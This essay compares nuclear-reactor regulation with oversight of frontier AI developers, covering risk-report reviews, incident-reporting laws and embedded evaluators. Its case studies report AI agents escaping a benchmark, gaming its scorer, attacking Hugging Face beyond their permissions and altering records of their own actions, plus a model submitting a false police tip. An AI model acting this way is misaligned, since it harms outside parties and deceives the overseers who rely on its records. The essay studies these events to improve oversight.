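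Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to screen an employee who goes on to sabotage its systems, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might also connect a capable agent to a weaker model that can provide dangerous information about pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. A drug that has already left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next.

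The comparison with banks seems right for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can change the filters, tools and access rules at any time. It fits less well once a company has published a model's weights, which are more like the drug. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers. An inspector could use the threshold to decide which companies to visit, but would still need criteria for judging whether a company is safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the detailed requirements open.

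Under a nuclear licence, the regulator can inspect both the company's safety process and its equipment, rather than having to choose between them. The NRC holds the same company to a pressure limit and to the quality assurance requirements in Appendix B, so an inspector who doubts the paperwork can inspect the pump.

### The missing survey answer

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a published process inspection of an AI developer. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given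 modest improvements to its tools.

Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains that five people had at first given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, but one of the five never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR wrote that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

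METR found worse problems with the survey than a single answer out of 16, which might not matter much. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 per cent. Fifteen such answers are very weak evidence of whether a risk is "very low". METR recommended adding an option below 1 per cent or letting employees enter any figure.

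Anthropic had also followed up only on the worrying answers. If two of the other 11 employees had ticked "unlikely" by mistake, nobody would have asked them about it, so the follow-up could correct errors in only one direction. The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction, because the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

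Even a perfect survey would not have closed another gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of research, but METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. So the process review showed that Anthropic's argument was weak, but METR needed evidence about the model to decide whether the conclusion was still true.

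Anthropic told METR about the missing answer in correspondence, and no reader could have worked it out from the risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review for METR, published in October, used only the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can find a bad argument, but they have little chance of noticing that a good argument misdescribes the data. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both reviews. It didn't use that right, but a licensing inspector could not accept such a condition.

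### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the same part of Anthropic's next report, this time with much better access, including to a private version of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

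In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its investigation.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be more than two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

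"Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been literally correct for a reading of 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 0.03. After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR's main estimate for the autumn was 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A reactor's trip setting includes an allowance for error. With a similar allowance, 1.97 would have counted as reaching a threshold of 2.

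The threshold also covers a speed-up that the company expects. If the measured pace was already 1.97 and the models were still improving, it would have been hard to argue that Anthropic didn't expect to reach 2. The company eventually said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether it should have said so in August. An inspector could establish the narrower but still useful fact that the public had read a more confident sentence than the one in the private report.

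### The Nimrod and safety on paper

The main objection to process inspection is that a developer can keep excellent records and still fail to understand a danger. An inspector might confirm that the developer ran every test in its protocol on time, had the results checked independently and filed them correctly, even if none of those tests can detect the danger.

The best-known example of safety on paper comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct.

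The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had finished it the year before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the crash. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented the results, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work.

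Anthropic's August report is structured like a safety case, with numbered claims that support one another. One claim is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A model with this flaw would pursue, across many situations, aims its developer did not intend. Four other claims support this one. The first is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such a flaw unlikely, which is uncomfortably close to the reasoning about the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. But the other three draw on different evidence, and the report lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

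Having four arguments helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose each has a 50% chance of failing to reveal a hidden flaw. If they were independent, all four would fail one time in 16. But if they all depend on how models behave during tests, a flawed model that behaves well in every test could make all four fail at once.

The objection is stronger for AI than it was for the Nimrod. A competent engineer could have looked inside the aircraft and seen fuel pipes close to a hot duct. The NRC can also rely on physical signs of bad management. Its *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2013) gives as a key premise of the whole oversight process that if a company is poor at finding and fixing problems, inspectors will see the results in the plant's performance. Pumps fail and unplanned trips become more common, usually well before anything disastrous happens. A careless AI developer may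 have many visible small failures too, such as outages and embarrassing chatbot replies, but nobody knows whether these become more common before a serious failure.

### Errors that no model test would find

Part of this objection has a good answer. The Nimrod's problem was visible on paper as well as in the aircraft, and anyone who had counted the open hazards on the list would have known that the work was unfinished. The crash is therefore stronger evidence against accepting a safety case without reading it than against inspecting how companies manage risk.

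Inspectors can find some errors only by examining the developer's safety process. Testers could have run Opus 4.6 on any number of tasks without learning that an employee had skipped a survey question. METR could not have learned from test scores that Anthropic's private estimate was less definite than its public one. Tests of a model also can't show that too many employees can copy its weights, or that a manager ignored an objection to its release.

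Anthropic found another such error itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, which led it to retroactively raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Testing the underlying model could not have revealed the gap, because nothing was wrong with the weights. Sending harmful requests through the affected route probably would have, but only if a tester had thought to try that route. An inspector with a list of every route to the model could have asked when someone last checked the filter on each.

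The disclosure also shows why an inspector should be careful about punishing a company for what its records contain. A company that expects to lose its licence over a gap like this has a strong reason to stop looking for gaps, or to describe them vaguely. The NRC faced the same problem with white findings and decided to be more lenient with companies that find their own faults. An AI regulator could do the same, while treating a concealed fault much more severely than a reported one. Separate rules on reporting incidents would help it detect concealment.

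None of this helps with a danger that neither the developer nor the inspector knows how to detect, but the inspector can check whether the developer admits this limit. If a risk report concludes that a hidden flaw is "very unlikely", the inspector can ask which test would have found it and how often that test has caught flaws that researchers planted. If the developer has no figure, "very unlikely" is an opinion, and the developer should state in the report whose opinion it is.

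The inspector should also sometimes check the records against the systems they describe. Procedure 71152 directs NRC inspectors to focus on results and suggests that they walk through the systems whose records they are reading. At an AI developer, the inspector could take a jailbreak logged as fixed and try it again on the live model.

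## Reporting duties after an event: reactors and frontier AI

Even resident inspectors miss most of what happens at a nuclear plant, so the company that runs it has to report certain events itself. Most of the triggers for a report are conditions at the plant, such as a safety system that would not have worked, and they apply even if nobody was hurt. California and the European Union also have reporting duties for AI developers, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. These duties depend much more on harm that has already happened than the reactor duties do.

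### Calls within one, four or eight hours

Section 50.72 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), covers urgent events. A company that declares an emergency must call the NRC's operations centre right after it tells state or local authorities, and within an hour of the declaration. It must also call within an hour if its staff deliberately depart from the technical specifications because they see no other way to protect the public.

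The company has four hours to call if the reactor trips unexpectedly while running, if emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or if operators begin a shutdown that the licence requires. It must also call if it plans a press release about a safety matter. Events it has eight hours to report include a seriously degraded safety barrier, emergency equipment that starts in response to a real signal, and any fault that "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job.

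Suppose technicians find that a faulty reference device has put some of a plant's four pressure channels out of adjustment. The reactor is running normally, and the pressure never came near its limit. Tripping the reactor takes two good channels. If two channels were wrong, the other two could still have tripped it, so the company probably doesn't have to call the regulator. It does have to file a written report, because a single cause disabled two independent channels. If three were wrong, the trip might have failed, and the company would probably also have to call within eight hours.

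After the first call, the company must also immediately report any worsening, the results of its checks, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The company must keep the line open if the NRC asks. Companies that run reactors licensed under the newer Part 53 have a similar duty, set out in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

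The NRC typically posts these notices on its website by the next business day. Its *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) lists a batch for every working day of October that year.

### The written report and the study of precursors

Section 50.73, the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, gives the company 60 days from discovering an event to send a fuller account, called a licensee event report. The section also covers some events that don't require a call, such as the two faulty channels. It generally applies to events from the three years before discovery, so a company can't ignore an old fault just because the equipment works now.

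The report must be clear to someone who knows reactors but has never seen that plant. It gives the times, the causes if known, how staff discovered each failure, and what other equipment could have done the same job. It also gives the manufacturer and model number of each failed part, so that other plants can check whether they have the same part. The NRC publishes a guide, NUREG-1022, on which events must be reported.

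NRC analysts then look for precursors, events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. They take what happened as given and calculate the probability that the rest of the accident would have followed. In the earlier example of a broken emergency pump, suppose the normal water supply had also failed during those 30 days. Only the backup pump would have been left, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts. The event's core damage probability would therefore be 1 in 1,000, even if the backup had worked. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

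An event at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio shows why such events should be studied. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut the emergency cooling because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the crew closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues that other crews could make the same mistake. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island when the same thing happened there 18 months later. The NRC also knew about the Ohio event, so a report alone would not have been enough without someone working out what it meant for other plants and telling them.

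### Proposed cuts to the telephone calls

The NRC may soon require fewer nonemergency calls. gHale lists updated rules for nonemergency reports among the changes in the agency's September 2026 proposal (Federal Register document 2026-19568). According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), that proposal incorporated an older project on the same subject, which began with a 2018 petition from the industry group NEI to abolish all nonemergency calls.

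NRC staff did not go that far. In the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), they proposed keeping five triggers, including unexpected trips and seriously degraded barriers, and dropping six:

- emergency cooling water entering the reactor;
- other safety equipment starting in response to a real signal;
- a fault that could have disabled a safety function;
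- a planned press release or a notice to another government agency;
- taking a contaminated person to hospital;
- a major loss of emergency communications or monitoring.

Events of the first three kinds would still appear in a written report within 60 days. The other three have no direct equivalent in section 50.73, so the NRC would have to learn of them another way, such as from its resident inspectors. One staff member formally objected that the change would make the agency less open and shift work onto those inspectors. Another suggested keeping some of the calls but allowing more than eight hours for making them.

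The staff estimated a net benefit of only $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, and acknowledged that headquarters and the public would hear about some events later. Dropping the press-release trigger seems harmless, since the NRC would see the press release. The case for dropping the "could have prevented" trigger is weaker, because that trigger is the best at catching a dangerous fault before anything happens. The September 2026 proposal does not have to follow the 2024 draft on either point.

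### Three laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
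- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain types will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth reporting trigger is the only one that does not require harm. It excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

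New York's RAISE Act originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. The version the legislature passed in 2025 included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was clear evidence of a greater risk of severe harm. The amended law largely adopts California's definition, but has a shorter reporting deadline and a different recipient for reports.

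The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The accompanying Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for the first report and calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

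| Regime | Main trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC calls | Emergencies and listed plant conditions | 1, 4 or 8 hours | NRC operations centre | Usually the next business day | Fines or action against the licence |
| NRC written reports | A longer list of plant conditions | 60 days from discovery | NRC | Public, apart from protected information | Fines or action against the licence |
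| California, SB 53 | Harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
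| EU AI Act and Code | Four kinds of serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days from awareness, under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code's reporting deadlines are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. The Code is voluntary, so missing a deadline does not automatically break the law, but it would make it harder for a company to argue that it reported without undue delay.

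### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026, and about 700 of the 1,200 on an unapproved message board went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research prototype, which led the attack. The agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

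The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert at OpenAI on 19 July led staff to evidence on 20 July that their own agents were responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

If 20 July counts as the date of discovery and the attack was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to California. Nobody is known to have been injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the three harm triggers don't apply and only the deception trigger remains. The agents altered records of their own actions, and the exclusion for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the benchmark tested hacking rather than dishonesty. But the agents' target was an automated scorer, and OpenAI could argue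 that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", or that fooling it did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The first argument seems weak to the extent that OpenAI relied on those records to see what its agents were doing. The second is harder to settle, because the law gives no way to measure the increase in risk.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July, but it is also unclear whether the attack would have qualified for reporting under that law.

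Under the EU Code, the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July. The Act has no separate category for such breaches, so OpenAI could argue that the attack caused none of the four listed harms. It could also cite the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both models took part in the attack, but the exemption might cover only the prototype and not GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached the real world, though OpenAI had not planned to test them there. The Commission could not impose fines under these rules until 2 August, after all of these dates except California's.

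The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report in California, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Most of what the public learned came from voluntary disclosures. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI followed on 26 August with a 37-page report, alongside an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's account contained more technical evidence than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the attack also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

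### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case did far less damage. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic publicly disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

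None of the three AI laws clearly required a report. California's law did not clearly require one because the tip caused no death or injury and was not an attempt to deceive Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small to count as a frontier model. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and its definition would have led to the same result. In the EU, a false tip could indirectly cause serious harm if it led police to arrest the wrong person, but that did not happen here. The research exemption would be harder to use than in OpenAI's case, because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market.

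Even if the tip had qualified, California's 15-day reporting period would have started only when Anthropic discovered it, so any part of the two months before the discovery would not have counted. Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report the event, but it responded seriously by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Harm, detection and internal use

A nuclear company must report a disabled safety system because it could have led to an accident. Except under California's deception trigger, an AI developer usually has to report only after an accident has happened. A condition trigger for AI might require a report whenever an agent leaves its test environment, uses credentials nobody gave it, or acts on an outside system without permission. The attack on Hugging Face would have met all three conditions, and the police tip would have met at least the last.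 Nobody would have had to estimate the risk of catastrophe in either case.

A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attack had peaked and subsided a week before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI went public the day after finding the evidence, so the delay came from its monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. A four-hour deadline makes sense for reactors because operators know within seconds when a reactor trips. For AI incidents, a regulator would need a separate standard for detection, such as a maximum time before someone reviews alerts about agents with internet access.

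Recording how long detection took would also help. SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It does not require the form to cover the date or method of discovery, although licensee event reports must include the method. A regulator that had the incident and discovery dates for 50 incidents could see which developers were slow to notice their own agents' actions.

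Both cases also involved models working inside the company, where safeguards may be weaker. OpenAI's agents ran without the protections it uses for its public products. California's law covers internal use, and large developers must regularly summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. EU law is less clear on internal use because it exempts research, and that exemption covers the period when a developer knows least about a new model.

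Finally, AI developers have no shared categories for events. Licensee event reports use standard codes for systems and components, so analysts can count failures of the same type of pump across the country. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, described 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Without common definitions, nobody can tell whether 44 is a high number, or whether a developer that reports ten incidents is less safe than one that reports five or just better at finding them.

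### Should developers report near misses?

The main argument for reporting near misses is that serious accidents are rare and their warning signs are more common. If, for illustration, the same weakness causes one disaster for every 200 harmless escapes, a regulator that hears only about disasters gets its first report too late. The 1977 valve failure shows that a harmless event can follow almost the same steps as a disaster. Under the EU Code, developers' reports on a serious incident include data on related near misses, but developers don't have to report near misses that aren't connected to a serious incident.

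According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts. Nuclear companies follow a similar order. They call the regulator on the day of an event and explain it within 60 days.

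Over-reporting is also a problem. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut reports about events with little or no safety significance, and the agency was still trying to reduce them in 2026. AI could produce far more reports. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and an agent tries something forbidden in one of every 10,000, reporting each attempt would mean 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would describe blocked attempts that no official needs to read about.

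A regulator could instead take monthly counts of blocked attempts and require individual reports only when an agent succeeds. If 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, there would be one report a day. An agent still active in someone else's system would justify a call within hours. Similarly, the NRC exempts a single failed component from some reports if working backup equipment could have done the same job. The regulator would still need the monthly counts because a sudden rise in blocked attempts could mean that agents were getting closer to succeeding.

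Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit what developers publish than what they report to the regulator. A detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it, and logs may contain customers' data. The developer could send the details to the regulator and publish a short notice with the date, the type of event, the models involved and whether the problem has ended. California's anonymised yearly summary seems inadequate because another developer using the same vulnerable software might need the warning within days.

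The hardest objection to answer is that reporting duties may lead companies to stop looking for faults. The same objection applies to inspecting a developer's records. The three AI laws add to the problem because their deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that never looks may never have to report. Anthropic might have avoided the complaint from the Philadelphia police if it had not searched its records.

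To encourage reporting, American aviation lets pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. If the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. Similar leniency for near misses would give AI developers one less reason to stay silent, but a developer that doesn't monitor its agents would still have nothing to report. An AI regulator would therefore also have to test the monitoring by planting reportable actions and measuring how many days the developer takes to report them.

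## Outside inspectors inside AI companies

An independent assessor needs access to a developer's internal operations to test its monitoring with planted actions or compare its private risk report with the public one. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its systems and staff. A few researchers did this in 2026. They are the closest counterparts AI has to the NRC's resident inspectors, but they could enter only because the companies invited them.

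### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team's time was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 27 person-weeks, roughly what two NRC residents spend at one plant in three months. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

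METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, a 1.9-fold speedup, came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

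METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, for example, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it called the 80 per cent figure substantially uncertain.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of what it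 could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is plausible, since competitors would like to know what makes Anthropic's research faster. But if METR had made a mistake, outside scientists would need the same information to show it.

Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, although it presumably knew its own figures. Anthropic says this division is one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development. It has published its own snapshot of all three, but METR did not verify how the computing power was divided.

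On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings and can require redactions only within categories defined in advance. That is better than a right to redact anything non-public, but Anthropic still decides what belongs in each category.

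### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

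The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the attack had damaged security, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. A licensing inspector would need answers to nearly all of these questions before deciding whether the company could keep operating.

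On their first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The two sets together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This was a good check, though it relied on message records that OpenAI had also supplied.

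The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

### Too much to read

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of text fragments. A transcript of 3 million fragments, or about 2 million words, would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 133 hours to read. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 87 years of full-time work.

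The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

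Some of the agents had also altered records of their own actions, so not all of the evidence was reliable to begin with.

Three people could not have done this investigation in six days without AI help. But they used a model closely related to the one under investigation to summarize the evidence, which is a weakness that a regulator could reduce. For example, investigators could run another company's open-weight model on OpenAI's servers and compare the two models' summaries. They would still have to check samples by hand, because different models can make the same mistakes.

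OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed the public report to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The investigators also knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their conclusions may be sound despite that influence, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not depend on companies' invitations.

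### Guests and residents

The table compares the terms of both visits with those of an NRC resident.

| | NRC resident inspector | METR at Anthropic, August to October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Legal right to go wherever regular employees can | Anthropic's permission | OpenAI's invitation |
| Duration | Full time, for up to ten years at one site | Eleven weeks | Six days |
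| Choice of subject | The NRC decides | Anthropic dropped one planned check | Seven agreed questions |
| Control over publication | The NRC publishes its reports, apart from protected information | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| Power to compel | The NRC can demand records, impose fines and order a shutdown | None | None |

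A resident inspector cannot suspend a plant's licence herself, but her agency can. If a plant manager refused to show her the repair log, the refusal itself would become a problem for the company. When Anthropic dropped the computing check, METR could report this but could not insist on doing the check.

The same limit applies after an evaluator finds a fault, whereas an NRC inspector can go back and look at a repaired pump. METR lists two other three-week stays, at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which researchers tested the systems that monitor the companies' own agents and found new vulnerabilities at both. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this.

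### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) makes the harshest criticism, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR's staff of about 35 is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees, and objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

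The charge that METR isn't independent seems overstated. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's employee survey and disputed the company's account of whether its models had reached a warning threshold. A friendly auditor could easily have avoided doing either. But Gyges is right about the power to end the arrangement, and METR's honesty doesn't solve that problem. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

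Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, raises a different concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge the investigators' work.

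By that standard, the OpenAI investigation did better than the longer one at Anthropic. Cotra wrote that anyone who read the Hugging Face report carefully could interpret it about as well as she could. Readers of the Anthropic assessment can't do the same, because its most informative evidence is missing. Evaluators can learn more by spending longer inside a company, but the public benefits less if they can't share what they learn.

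### Supervision modelled on banking

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks. A proposal called dedicated continuous supervision would go further by giving AI companies a government supervisor with legal powers.

"Dedicated" means that a team works on one company for long enough to understand it. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. "Continuous" means that information arrives all year. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors also meet regularly with everyone from specialists to board members, and ask questions such as how a manager became comfortable with a decision. They can demand documents beyond the standard reports.

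Bank supervisors usually examine how a bank manages risk. They look at the underlying data when a question is especially important or they suspect the bank's account is incomplete. An AI supervisor could work the same way, for instance by rerunning a safety test whose result looked too good.

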